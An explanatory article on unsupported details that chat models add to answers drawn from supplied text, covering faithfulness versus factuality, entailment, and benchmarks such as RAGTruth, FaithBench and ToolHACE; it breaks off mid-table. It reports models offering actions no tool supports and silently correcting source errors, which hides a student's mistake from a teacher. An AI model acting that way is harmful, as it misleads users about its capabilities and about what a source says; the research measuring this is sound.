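# Unsupported details that chat models add to answers drawn from a given text

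## Answering a question from a supplied text

An unsupported addition is a factual detail in a chat model's answer that the source text does not state, imply or contradict. It occurs when a model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini correctly answers a question from a text (a contract, a help page, a handful of search results) and then adds an extra clause. That clause might give a date, a name, a price or a condition, and it can sound exactly like something the text would contain.

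In this invented example, a help page reads, "The Standard plan costs £20 a month and includes three users. Customers can cancel at any time." A customer asks, "How much is the Standard plan?" The model answers, "It costs £20 a month, and you get 10% off if you pay yearly." The price comes from the page, but the model added the discount.

### How the text reaches the model

A chat model is a neural network that continues text. Training on an enormous amount of writing sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes next. What the model retains from training is its *parametric knowledge*. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) points out that because this knowledge is only implicit in the weights, it is expensive to update, and statements based on it are hard to trace to a source. It also includes nothing from after training ended. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the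 Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news as examples of what it lacks.

Somebody has to supply a fact like the price of the Standard plan along with the question. The supplied text is called the *context*, and answering from it is called *grounded question answering*. In the simplest case, the user pastes the text in.

In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search step finds the text. Software first cuts a collection of documents into chunks and stores them in an index. When a question arrives, the software scores the chunks against it by shared words, closeness in meaning or both, and passes the best ones to the model. The default, according to Tang and colleagues, is to join these chunks to the prompt as ordinary text, though engineers have also devised elaborate alternatives. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness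 of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha and colleagues, 2023) used a typical template, with an instruction to answer from the passages below, then four or eight passages with their titles, then the question, then the word "Answer" and a colon for the model to continue from. In newer, "agentic" systems, the model determines whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

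The context can also come from a tool, such as a database query or a weather service. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the model produces a request, and the developer's application runs it and returns the output. The model receives a description of the tool and the result, but never the tool's code. In the example in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model calls a weather tool for San Francisco and then writes that it is 15 degrees Celsius there with partly cloudy skies. If the model had added that it would rain by evening, with no forecast in the result, that would also have been an unsupported addition.

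By whichever route the context arrives, the model ends up with one long sequence made of instructions, context and question. Software breaks this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that might come next, a sampling rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added until the answer ends. For a context c, a question q and an answer made of tokens a₁ to aₙ:

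P(a₁ … aₙ | c, q) = P_θ(a₁ | c, q) × P_θ(a₂ | c, q, a₁) × … × P_θ(aₙ | c, q, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

The context c and the weights θ both enter the formula at every step. A context that includes the price can make "£20" overwhelmingly likely after "It costs", but the weights still affect each prediction, and nothing in the procedure checks the next clause against the supplied text before the model writes it.

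The finished answer also doesn't show where its words came from, even when it is correct. Tang and colleagues warn that a model given the right passage may still draw on what it retained from training. A citation may only attach a source to something the model would have written anyway. To credit the passage, they argue, one has to show that the model could not answer correctly without it and that supplying it changed the answer. For the help page, this would mean asking again with the page removed or with £20 changed to £25.

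### Claims, spans and two kinds of agreement

To check the answer about the Standard plan, it helps to break it into *claims*, meaning single factual statements that one can check on their own. It has two:

- The Standard plan costs £20 a month.
- A customer who pays yearly gets 10% off.

The page states the price outright. Anyone who accepts the page must accept the claim, a relation that logicians and computational linguists call *entailment*. The discount is a different matter. Neither the three users nor the right to cancel has any bearing on it, and no sentence mentions yearly payment. But the page does not rule a discount out either, since a company can perfectly well charge £20 a month and take something off for a year paid up front. So the page neither entails the claim nor conflicts with it, which makes the claim an unsupported addition. An answer of £25 a month would have been a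 *contradiction*. (Real answers are often less tidy, with details that a text half implies.)

A *span* is the stretch of words in an answer that a checker marks as unsupported or wrong, here "and you get 10% off if you pay yearly". In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had people mark spans in nearly 18,000 model answers. One answer advised booking a 3D ultrasound between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy "for the best pictures". The source passage gave those weeks as suitable for the scan but put the best pictures between 24 and 30 weeks, so the annotators marked the phrase as a conflict. Deciding where a span starts and stops is harder than deciding whether an answer has a fault. The two annotators who worked on each answer agreed 91.8% of the time on whole answers and 78.8% of the time on spans. In the discount answer, one careful person might start the span at "and", another at "10%".

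There remains the question of what an answer should agree with. *Faithfulness* is agreement with the context, whatever is true in the world. *Factuality* is agreement with the world, whatever the context says. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two tests down formally. Let R be the reference text, let R ⊨ c mean that R entails the claim c, and let R ⊨ ¬c mean that R contradicts it. Then:

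- An answer fails on faithfulness if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ c does not hold.
- An answer fails on factuality if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c, or any specific, checkable claim that is false.

The page neither entails nor contradicts the claim that the company gives 10% off for yearly payment. The answer is therefore unfaithful to the page, but the page can't be used to check whether the discount is real. If the company does offer it, the answer is true but unfaithful. If it doesn't, the answer fails on both faithfulness and factuality, because a single bad claim is enough to fail either test, even when the price is correct.

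The factuality test as written treats a contradiction of R as an error, which works only if R is right. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which R is wrong. The document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. When asked where they took place according to the document, a model answers that they were in Paris. This is true of the world but unfaithful to the document, which is what the user asked about.

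People use the word "hallucination" for both kinds of failure, which causes much confusion. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the meaning widened from output not grounded in the input to untrue output in general. An influential 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues still defined it as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", but many later authors extended "source" to cover world knowledge. Bang and colleagues object to this, arguing that factuality needs an outside authority on what is true, whereas hallucination can be defined by what the model had access to in its training data or input. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) distinguishes "factuality hallucination" from "faithfulness hallucination" and puts unsupported details in a summary under the second.

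When a model answers from a supplied text, an unsupported detail counts as a failure of faithfulness to that text. Valjakka and colleagues study factual correctness, but they accept that faithfulness is often what people mean to measure in RAG and summarisation.

### Why the error is easy to miss

The customer wanted a price and got the right one. Someone who checked the page would find £20 there and might well stop checking. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because people who see a model get familiar things right come to trust it on other things. The same thing seems likely to happen within a single sentence, where readers trust the invented half because the other half is correct, though the report does not test this.

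Adlakha and colleagues show GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, adding an unsupported detail when asked where the band One Direction are from. The model answered London, England, which matched the reference answer, but also mentioned Mullingar, an Irish town that did not appear in the supplied passage. The Mullingar detail is correct. The researchers also imagine a model that names Ottawa as the capital of Canada and adds a population figure. When scoring correctness, they ignore the population figure and judge only the part that answers the question.

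Tests of question answering traditionally compare a model's answer with a short reference answer. The strictest method, exact match, accepts an answer only if it contains the same words and nothing else. This suits chat models badly. In the 2023 study by Adlakha and colleagues, exact match accepted only 22% of the answers that human judges accepted as correct. The study therefore preferred *recall*, the share of words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. Recall is a reasonable measure of correctness, but it doesn't penalise unsupported additions. Suppose the reference answer for the price of the Standard plan is "£20 a month", and a model gives that price but adds a discount the text doesn't mention. All three reference words appear in the model's answer, so recall is 3/3 with or without the discount. This is why the study scored faithfulness to the text separately.

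Human graders can also be told to overlook unsupported details. *SMILE* (2025), which proposes a metric for question answering, told its annotators to mark a response "clearly correct" if it answers the question, even when it includes other information that may or may not be factual. In its example, the question asks which brand of soda a picture shows. The response names Coca-Cola and adds that it is the world's best-selling soda and has over 60 flavours, and annotators were to mark it clearly correct. The answer about the Standard plan would also get the top mark under this rule.

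Catching an unsupported detail like the discount takes a separate question. The grading prompt in *WangchanLion and WangchanX MRC Eval* (2024), an evaluation of reading comprehension, has one item on whether the answer matches the reference and another on whether it includes information not found in the context, "even if correct". The discount answer would get a yes on both. *HalluScore* (2026) uses the term "partial hallucination" for an answer that is right on the main point but adds incorrect or unsupported details.

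### The early "closed-domain" definition

Before ChatGPT was released, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described this problem in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The paper introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained on answers that people had written or ranked. In "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarisation and closed-domain question answering, the output should contain only information from the input. On such tasks, the InstructGPT models made up information that was not in the input 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

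Those figures come from people marking whether each output contained a hallucination, and the comparison pools InstructGPT models of different sizes. The figures also mix kinds of task, so the 21% is not a rate for question answering alone. In the set of customer prompts whose make-up the paper reports, summarisation accounted for 4.2% and closed question answering for only 2.6%. The 21% includes any output with made-up information, whether or not the rest of it was right. It is also long out of date as a guide to current models.

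The raters' instructions also cover this fault, under both truthfulness and helpfulness. A *truthful* summary does not make up details that are missing from the input. A *helpful* output does not assume extra context beyond what the user gave, so a polite reply to an email should not say that the writer is busy this time but free next weekend. The helpfulness rule makes an exception for "things like facts about the world", which creates some tension, because a company's yearly discount, if it exists, is as much a fact about the world as the population of Ottawa.

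A year later, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* distinguished two kinds of hallucination. In closed-domain hallucination, a model is told to use only the information in a given context but "makes up extra information that was not in that context". In open-domain hallucination, it confidently gives false information about the world without reference to any particular input. On OpenAI's internal evaluations, GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones. The passage doesn't give the underlying rates, and GPT-4 itself was the classifier for part of the closed-domain scoring.

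Under OpenAI's 2022 definition, a question about a supplied text calls for an answer from that text, even without an instruction to use nothing else. The 2023 definition requires that instruction. The customer who asked about the Standard plan didn't give one, so under the 2023 definition the discount counts as a closed-domain hallucination only if the company had told the model to keep to the help page.

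## What counts as an unsupported addition

The yearly discount is an easy case, because nothing on the help page has any bearing on it. Suppose the model had instead told the customer one of these:

- Twelve months on the Standard plan cost £240.
- There is no fee for cancelling.

Neither sentence appears on the page. The first follows from multiplying the monthly price, and few people would object to it. Many readers would infer the second from "Customers can cancel at any time", but a company could allow that and still charge a cancellation fee. Whether the second sentence counts as an unsupported addition depends on how much a reader may infer from a text.

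### Entailment and ordinary inference

A text supports a claim when it entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the text is. The text neither entails nor contradicts an unsupported addition. Researchers who work on entailment call this relation "neutral".

A text can entail a claim without repeating it. For example, several sentences can support a claim together. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, give an invented example about a free trial. In three sentences, the policy limits a promotional extension to the free-trial plan, restricts it to new users with a verified identity, and lets eligible users request one extension of seven days. One claim in the answer to the customer is that verified new users can extend the free trial once, by seven days. No single sentence of the policy contains all of that, but the three together entail it. The answer also includes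 an offer of priority email support, which the policy never mentions.

A text can also support a claim that it never states. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries. One source document reports that the city of Eugene was chosen to host the 2021 athletics world championships without a bidding process, as Osaka had been for 2007. The summary adds that this was "not the first time" a host had been chosen that way. The document doesn't say so, but the claim follows from the Osaka example. About 61% of the sentences restated something in the source and another 13% followed from it less directly, so a checker who required a matching statement would have rejected roughly one in six supported sentences.

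*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning from a supplied text, labels questions by a similar rule. A question is grounded if a reader can derive its answer, whether a fact, inference or conclusion, from the passage alone. A question that asks what the passage's author assumed but did not state is not grounded, because the assumption is a premise missing from the passage.

Every inference from a text uses some outside knowledge, if only of what the words mean. Ding and colleagues try to define how much is allowed. They always allow knowledge of the language, but they don't automatically allow knowledge of the world, which they call E. In one of their examples, a document says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus got his first green jacket in 1963, when he was the youngest person yet to wear one, and that he had six by 1986. A summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. This is a paraphrase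 to readers who know that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket, but new information to those who don't.

Ding and colleagues call a claim "Out-Dependent" if the text alone does not entail it but the text and outside knowledge together do. They call a claim "Fabricated" if the text does not contradict it and even outside knowledge cannot support it. In their data, 9% of sentences were Out-Dependent and 12% were Fabricated. Strictly speaking, both are unsupported additions, though a reader may well forgive one that is true.

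Annotators without such a rule tend to accept additions that rely on familiar knowledge. Ding and colleagues re-examined examples from FaithBench, an earlier collection of labelled summaries. One passage said that the Booker Prize was in its 46th year, and the summary gave the year as 2014. All the original annotators had judged the date consistent with the passage, although working it out requires knowing when the prize began.

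The line between language and the world is also blurry. Ding and colleagues count pragmatics, the study of what people normally mean by what they say, as part of language. On that basis, "can cancel at any time" could convey "free of charge", but cancellation fees could equally be a matter of company practice. The definitions don't settle this, so it is safer for a customer with money at stake to treat "free of charge" as unsupported.

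### RAGTruth and its four types of error

RAGTruth, the corpus with the 3D ultrasound example, shows how annotators have applied these distinctions to real answers. Niu and colleagues collected 17,790 answers by giving 2,965 prompts to each of six models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and a small model from Mistral. All six models are now old, but their errors are still useful for testing a definition.

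The prompts covered three tasks:

- **Question answering (989 prompts).** The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages. The prompt told them to rely strictly on the passages and supplied a sentence to use if the answer wasn't there.
- **Describing a business (1,033 prompts).** The models wrote an overview of a restaurant or nightlife venue from structured data and up to three customer reviews, with an instruction not to make up information.
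- **Summarising news (943 prompts).** The models got an article and a word limit, and no warning against additions.

Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field independently labeled each answer. They saw the context and all six answers on one page, highlighted each faulty span and assigned it one of four types. When their labels differed considerably, the answer got a third review.

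An *evident conflict* is a direct contradiction that a reader can check easily, such as a claim that a restaurant takes reservations when its data lists that field as "false". A *subtle conflict* shifts the meaning. For example, one reviewer complained that it was hard to get a table because the restaurant was always crowded, and a model wrote that the restaurant was "located in a crowded area".

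The remaining two types are additions. *Evident introduction of baseless information* covers invented details that the context doesn't support. *Subtle introduction of baseless information* covers answers that go beyond the context by adding inferred details, opinions or assumptions about what is usual. Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in question answering.

Three of the corpus's examples show what the entailment test demands.

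If the data lists only takeout for a restaurant and the model writes that customers can enjoy "takeout and delivery options", delivery is an unsupported addition. Many restaurants offer both, but one service doesn't entail the other. To support the claim, the context would need a delivery field set to "true" or a review by someone who had a meal delivered. The eight business attributes that Niu and colleagues kept include takeout, parking and WiFi but not delivery. If there had been a delivery field set to "false", the same words would have contradicted the data.

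Given a review that reads "Amazing happy hour and great people," a model writes that the happy hour is held "daily from 4 pm to 7 pm". The review shows only that there is a happy hour and that one customer liked it very much. The model has added a start time, an end time and a frequency, and each needs its own support. A line such as "Happy hour 4–7, seven days a week" would support all three. A review by someone who had cheap drinks there at five on a Tuesday would be consistent with the claim but wouldn't establish it.

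A recipe says to stir onions, cheese, salt, pepper and bacon into mashed potatoes, and a model's answer says "cooked onions". The word "cooked" is supported if an earlier step fries the onions or the ingredients list says "1 onion, sautéed". Otherwise it is unsupported, because a cook might reasonably use raw spring onions. The instruction supports "cooked bacon" no better, but most people would probably not notice that addition. Annotators are bound to differ over how much cooking knowledge a recipe takes for granted.

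Niu and colleagues class delivery as an evident addition, but the happy-hour times and the cooked onions as subtle ones. It is hard to see why, since the times are at least as specific as the delivery service and have no more support. One can state a test for whether a detail adds to the text or contradicts it, but whether an addition is "evident" or "subtle" depends more on the annotator's impression.

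Some fields in the restaurant data contain "null", meaning that the value is unknown. Models often treated this as "no" and wrote that the restaurant lacked the feature. A null WiFi field supports neither "it has WiFi" nor "it has no WiFi", so the annotators marked such statements as evident additions and gave them an extra tag. Counting null as "no" would remove 1,642 of the 14,289 spans in the whole corpus, and 209 of the 354 spans marked in GPT-4's restaurant descriptions.

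### Contradictions, omissions and offers the system can't honour

RAGTruth's types all concern errors in what an answer says. An answer can also leave out what the user asked for, or offer a service that the system doesn't have. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of answers based on tool output, separates these faults from additions. The last column below applies its five classes to a model that has used a tool to look up the Standard plan and received the facts on the help page.

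| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The answer agrees with the tool output and fully addresses the question | "It costs £20 a month." |
| Answer mismatch | The answer gives a value or fact that the tool output contradicts | "It costs £25 a month." |
| Overgeneration | The answer adds content without support in the tool output and claims no action by a tool | "It costs £20 a month, and you get 10% off if you pay yearly." |
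| Undergeneration | The answer omits information that the question required | Asked for the price and the number of users, the model gives only the price |
| Missing tool | The answer refers to an action or capability that no available tool can supply | "Would you like me to upgrade your account now?", when the system can only look up plans |

Overgeneration is the class for unsupported additions. Undergeneration, the class for omissions, has no spans because an omission leaves nothing in the answer to highlight. Not every omission is a fault, since someone who asks for the temperature doesn't need the weather station's coordinates. An offer to upgrade a customer's account adds no detail about the plan, but it misleads the customer about what the system can do.

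Each example in ToolHACE has only one label, for its main fault. An answer that got the price wrong and also invented a discount would count under one class, so the dataset doesn't record how often the two faults occur together.

To build the dataset, Ivanov and colleagues started from ToolACE, an existing collection of 11,300 dialogues in which a model calls software tools. They kept dialogues with at least one complete exchange, and had a language model fill in the tool result and final answer where a short dialogue stopped at the call. They then produced faulty examples by three routes:

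1. A large language model edited correct examples, following a few worked demonstrations for each class.
2. Programs altered the structured tool output directly, with a smaller model writing text where an edit needed it.
3. Four small models answered 2,500 of the dialogues in the ordinary way, which gave 9,163 usable answers. Two other models looked for errors in them, and GPT-4o reviewed the answers that both had flagged and a sample of those on which they disagreed.

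Some of the planted additions are made by deleting facts from the tool output, without adding words to the answer. In one example, a tool converts a printing colour into red, green and blue values, and the answer reports all three. The edit deletes the red and blue values from the tool output, which leaves them unsupported in the answer. Overgenerated answers tended to be longer than correct ones, so a detector could have learned to go by length. To prevent this, the researchers also made matching correct examples by leaving the answer unchanged and adding the missing facts to the tool output. Whether a sentence counts as an unsupported addition therefore depends on the tool output it is paired with.

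The finished dataset has 48,741 examples, of which 11,606 are for testing. Three other models checked the test examples, and the researchers kept an example if at least two of the models agreed with its label.

The paper uses its classes inconsistently. In its description of the language-model edits, the model creates undergeneration by adding an unsupported sentence to the answer. This is overgeneration by the table of definitions, and the prompts for the edits match the table, so the description seems to have swapped the names. Invented figures are a more awkward problem. The instructions to the models that judged the natural answers put ungrounded factual content under "missing tool", and the prompt for testing detectors does the same with invented names, amounts and dates. The 10% discount is therefore overgeneration by the table but a missing tool by those instructions. Anyone who counts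 additions among the natural answers should look in both classes.

### Two meanings of "extrinsic hallucination"

"Baseless information", "fabricated" and "overgeneration" all mean roughly the same thing. "Extrinsic hallucination" is easier to misunderstand. In the older usage, which the 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues made standard, an extrinsic hallucination is output that the source neither supports nor contradicts, while an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. The discount is extrinsic in this sense.

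Bang and colleagues redefine "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". They call a hallucination extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data, and intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input. They explicitly count content that the input doesn't support as intrinsic, which includes the discount. But their definition of "extrinsic" also keeps a condition from the older usage, that the input can neither support nor refute the content, and the discount meets that condition too. A rate of "extrinsic hallucination" may therefore measure additions to a supplied text or errors in answers from memory, depending on whose definition the researchers followed.

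### How far people agree

Even with a shared definition, people don't always mark the same text. The RAGTruth annotators agreed less often on spans (78.8%) than on whole answers (91.8%). *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one reason for the gap. For the same error, some annotators highlight only the main noun, others the whole phrase, and others the entire sentence.

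In one study, 40 participants corrected 150 Chinese answers instead of highlighting the errors, and software recorded what they deleted. Agreement on which words were wrong averaged 0.756, compared with 0.462 for the original highlighting of the same answers, on a scale where 1 means everyone agrees about every word. The participants also had different reference tools from the original annotators. They checked the answers against real-world facts, not a supplied text, so the result may not fully carry over to unsupported additions. Still, deleting "and you get 10% off if you pay yearly" leaves a grammatical sentence, which gives people a practical reason to delete exactly those words.

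Annotators who agree closely can also miss the same errors. When other researchers re-annotated 408 RAGTruth answers, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then used a language model to check the 2,675 answers in the test portion of the corpus. Its judgement differed from the original labels on 1,546 answers, and two of the researchers reviewed each of these. They found at least one error in 676 answers where the original annotators had marked none.

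Of the 3,540 spans they added, 39% were generalisations that went beyond the source. One article described Turkey as the easiest place from which to enter Syria, and the model called it "a common route to Syria" for people joining a terrorist group. A further 18% were inferences that the model stated as fact. An article on a possible defamation case explained that a student fraternity would have to establish damages. The model wrote that the fraternity "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm".

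Yu and colleagues treat these as errors that the first annotators missed. Many surely are, but some may reflect a stricter standard, since a lenient reader could accept "common route" as equivalent to "easiest place". The reviewers may also have been readier to find fault because a model had already questioned the answers they were reviewing. They did inspect 70 answers that the model had not questioned, and found over 98% of the labels correct. Either way, the first annotators' agreement does not guarantee that they found everything.

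*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a similar limit. Its annotators sorted sentences into "supported", "contradicted", "not mentioned" and "supplementary", and "supplementary" sentences counted as faithful. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

The figures for ToolHACE look better. Ten people each reviewed 50 examples, and their judgements matched the dataset's label for 93% of the overgeneration examples, 97% of both the correct answers and the undergeneration examples, 96% of the mismatches and 90% of the missing-tool examples. But these people were confirming existing labels, which is easier than finding an error in an unmarked answer, and many of the errors had been planted to fit a definition.

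The reviewers disagreed mostly about borderline cases. For overgeneration and undergeneration, they usually accepted the highlighted words but disputed whether the answer said too much or too little. A few reviewers considered it overgeneration when a correct answer ended by offering a further action, even though the offer was consistent with the tool output. Others were unsure whether a model leaves something out when it confirms a request without repeating the settings it applied.

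### Whether "supported or unsupported" is too coarse

Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, object to classifying answers only as supported or unsupported. They wrote a short report about a fictional company, Acme, with the sentence "Total revenue reached $847.2 million", and asked four commercial systems for its revenue in the second quarter of 2025. One repeated the figure, one quoted the surrounding words too, and one rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth rewrote the sentence to fit the question, treating "revenue" and "total revenue" as the same. All four answers would pass as supported, yet they call for different amounts of scrutiny. The label fits even less well for a question such as "Is Acme doing well?", because the model has to supply a meaning for "doing well" before any figure can count as evidence.

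One proposal is to replace the yes-or-no label with a set of *support relations*. A claim might be a direct quotation, a paraphrase, a deduction, a generalisation from evidence, or an inference that holds only under some further assumption. Readers seldom have time to check every claim, and a bare "supported" may discourage them from asking how the text supports it. An interface that showed the relation could direct them to the claims that most need checking, such as the claim that there is no cancellation fee. "Follows if cancelling is free whenever the page doesn't mention a charge" is more useful to a customer than either "supported" or "unsupported". The new labels would add nothing for the invented discount, because none of these relations connects it to the help page.

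The categories of a finer scale are harder to apply. Sarkar and colleagues concede that one can describe almost any inference as resting on a tacit premise, so the assumption-dependent relations could multiply without end. In their own example, a text says that a cat sat on a mat, and the inference that an animal sat on the mat relies on the background assumption that "a cat is an animal". Ding and colleagues, who count the meanings of words as part of the text, would presumably call this inference entailment. Annotators would also have to decide where one statement ends and the next begins, and what to do when excerpts from the same document conflict.

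Sarkar and colleagues have proposed, but not yet run, a study of whether people can apply such a scale consistently. They may not be able to, since reviewers in the ToolHACE check often agreed on the problem words but disagreed on how to classify them. Finer labels also take more work. Ding and colleagues added only two categories for doubtful cases, yet annotators had to find and cite a reliable web page with the missing fact for every Out-Dependent sentence.

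## Added details that happen to be true

Suppose the company really does take 10% off the Standard plan for yearly payment. It announced the offer, and the announcement was in the model's training data, but nobody added the offer to the help page. The customer who asked for the price gets the right price and a way to save £24 a year. The answer is still unfaithful to the page, but researchers disagree about whether to count it as an error.

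### The arguments for and against marking them

The strict argument has three premises:

1. The company offered the customer answers from its own pages.
2. The customer can't check the discount on the page that the answer came from.
3. The model's knowledge of the discount may be wrong or out of date.

If a chat model adds a discount that a company's page doesn't mention, the customer is relying on something the company didn't offer and the page can't confirm. A checker should therefore mark the discount as unsupported, even if it happens to be true. Niu and colleagues followed this rule in RAGTruth, marking a local officer's name that was missing from the source and a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards, while accepting that such details may be true. They argue that models often get detailed facts wrong, partly because knowledge from training goes out of date.

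Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) take a more lenient view in *FaithBench*. They write that users "often value the enrichment" that comes from a model's reasoning and factual knowledge. They don't measure this, but it seems plausible. In one of their examples, a passage mentions a visit by "President Biden" and the summary calls him Joe Biden. A checker who marks the first name as unsupported gives it the same weight as an invented casualty figure, and a developer who picks the model with the fewest marks may end up with a less useful one.

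Whether users can expect an answer drawn only from the source depends on the product. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, describe the implicit contract of commercial RAG systems as "answer from my documents or say you cannot". Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, similarly suggests that "accurate", for a chatbot with a knowledge base, might mean that the retrieved documents support every factual claim. That seems right for a company's help page. But someone who pastes a news article into a general chat model and asks what it is about has been given no such promise, and may be glad of some background. RAGTruth's annotators marked true additions both in answers to questions, where the prompt was strict, and in news summaries, where it wasn't.

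The customer could look for the discount elsewhere, such as on the company's pricing page, but they would first have to know which half of the sentence needs checking. A citation may not tell them, as Tang and colleagues warned. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) had six open-weight models answer questions from retrieved passages and cite them. They then changed a value, such as a date, throughout the passages, asked again, and counted a repeat of the original value as an answer from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these answers from memory included a citation, even though no passage still contained the original value. Answers that followed the passages included citations about as often.

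Do Rosario and colleagues loaded 1,000 web documents into three commercial systems and asked each system 1,000 factual questions three times. The documents turned out not to contain the answers to 18 of the questions. When the systems answered these questions anyway, OpenAI's was right in 6 of 12 cases, Google's in 33 of 53 and CustomGPT.ai's in 6 of 9. Across all the questions, each system was right in 97% to 98% of the cases it answered.

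Eighteen questions is a very small sample, and the researchers work for CustomGPT.ai. They also tested whole answers to deliberately hard questions, so a detail that a model adds may be more reliable than those answers. Still, the gap supports the third premise for specific facts. The researchers expect worse results with private documents, because a model's training data would contain nothing correct about them, but they did not test this. The premise is much weaker for a well-known politician's first name than for a company's current prices.

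### RAGTruth's "implicit_true" label

Niu and colleagues found a compromise. They marked true-seeming additions as hallucinations but gave them an extra tag, "implicit_true", so that anyone with a more lenient standard could leave them out. The tag means that a detail may be true, which is weaker than saying that someone has verified it. In question answering, the tag covered between a quarter and just over a third of the marked spans:

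| Model | Marked spans | Spans with the tag | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 89 | 33 | 37% |
| Llama 2 13B | 654 | 215 | 33% |
| Llama 2 70B | 529 | 168 | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 51 | 15 | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 594 | 164 | 28% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,010 | 251 | 25% |

Over all three tasks, the share was 13.5% (1,928 of 14,289 spans). It was about 10% for the business descriptions and 8% for the news summaries. The questions were about everyday life, which a model's training data probably covers at length, but the data is unlikely to include much about a particular restaurant.

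Leaving these spans out lowers the span count by exactly these shares, but it lowers the *response-level rate*, the share of answers with at least one marked error, only when an answer has no other marked span. GPT-4 had 51 marked spans in 48 of its 989 answers to questions, a rate of 4.9%. Without the 15 tagged spans, 36 remain, in at least 33 and at most 36 answers, so the rate falls to between 3.3% and 3.6%. GPT-3.5's rate falls from 7.6% to between 4.2% and 5.7%, so GPT-4's rate is still lower. For Llama 2 7B, whose faulty answers had about two marked spans each, the rate could be anywhere from 26% to the original 52%, based on these totals.

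Instructions for automatic graders often set one standard or the other. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs its summary grader to reject any sentence that is doubtful or adds information missing from the source. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) instructs its grader to find factual errors using the reference texts and the grader's own knowledge. The first grader would reject a true discount, while the second would accept it if it knew about the offer, so error rates from the two aren't comparable.

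### FaithBench's "benign" and "questionable" labels

Bao and colleagues tried to build the distinction into the labels themselves. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, labelled spans in 750 summaries, which ten models had written from 75 passages. They had three labels for suspect spans:

- **Questionable:** not clearly a hallucination, so people may disagree. A train is 2 hours 45 minutes late, and the summary says "almost 3 hours".
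- **Benign:** clearly a hallucination, but one that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports and that a reader would accept or welcome. The passage gives the price of "Tesla's Model S", and the summary says that Tesla makes the car.
- **Unwanted:** any other clear hallucination, which includes contradictions and additions that are not factual. Someone orders a pizza, and the summary says that it is yummy.

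An added discount would presumably count as benign if the company really offers it and unwanted otherwise. The annotator therefore has to know about the company as well as the page, and has to guess what readers would welcome.

Each summary took the worst label of any of its spans, from "benign" as the mildest to "unwanted" as the worst. The ranking of the models depended on which labels were counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 48% of its summaries, tying for third of ten models. When all three labels were counted, its rate rose to 83% and it fell to seventh, because another 21% of its summaries were labelled "benign", compared with 5% to 13% for the other models. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of unwanted hallucinations, at 40%, compared with 44% for GPT-3.5. With all three labels, GPT-3.5 had the lowest rate, at 61%, compared with 67% for GPT-4o.

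These models are now old, and the rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. The annotators also found the middle labels hard to apply. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they reached 0.75 when separating consistent summaries from unwanted ones. Agreement fell to 0.68 when "benign" was added as a third category, and to 0.58 when "questionable" was the third category and "benign" was merged into "consistent". The annotators had discussed their differences before reaching these scores, and agreement before the discussion was sometimes as low as zero.

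### When the source is wrong

A model may also correct a mistake in the source without saying so. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks for a summary of a student's essay that describes Confucius as an American philosopher of the Civil War period. If the model writes that he was Chinese and lived in the Spring and Autumn period, this is true, but the teacher can no longer see the student's mistake. The paper calls this behaviour "harmful factuality hallucination". A silent correction contradicts the source, so it is not an unsupported addition, but it raises the same question of whether a model may depart from the text if what it writes is true.

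To measure silent corrections, Li and colleagues replaced names of people, places and other entities in 1,000 Wikipedia texts. For "hard" replacements, a language model chose a plausible substitute of the same type. For "soft" ones, software added random noise to the name's numerical representation and took the nearest word in a fixed vocabulary. Five OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o4-mini) and three small Llama models then summarised the texts, rephrased them and answered questions about them. A program counted a silent correction when a summary or rephrasing contained the original name but not its replacement.

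| Task | Soft replacements silently corrected | Hard replacements silently corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 1.9% to 7.7% | 1.5% to 3.5% |
| Rephrasing | 0.5% to 10.5% | 0.7% to 3.1% |

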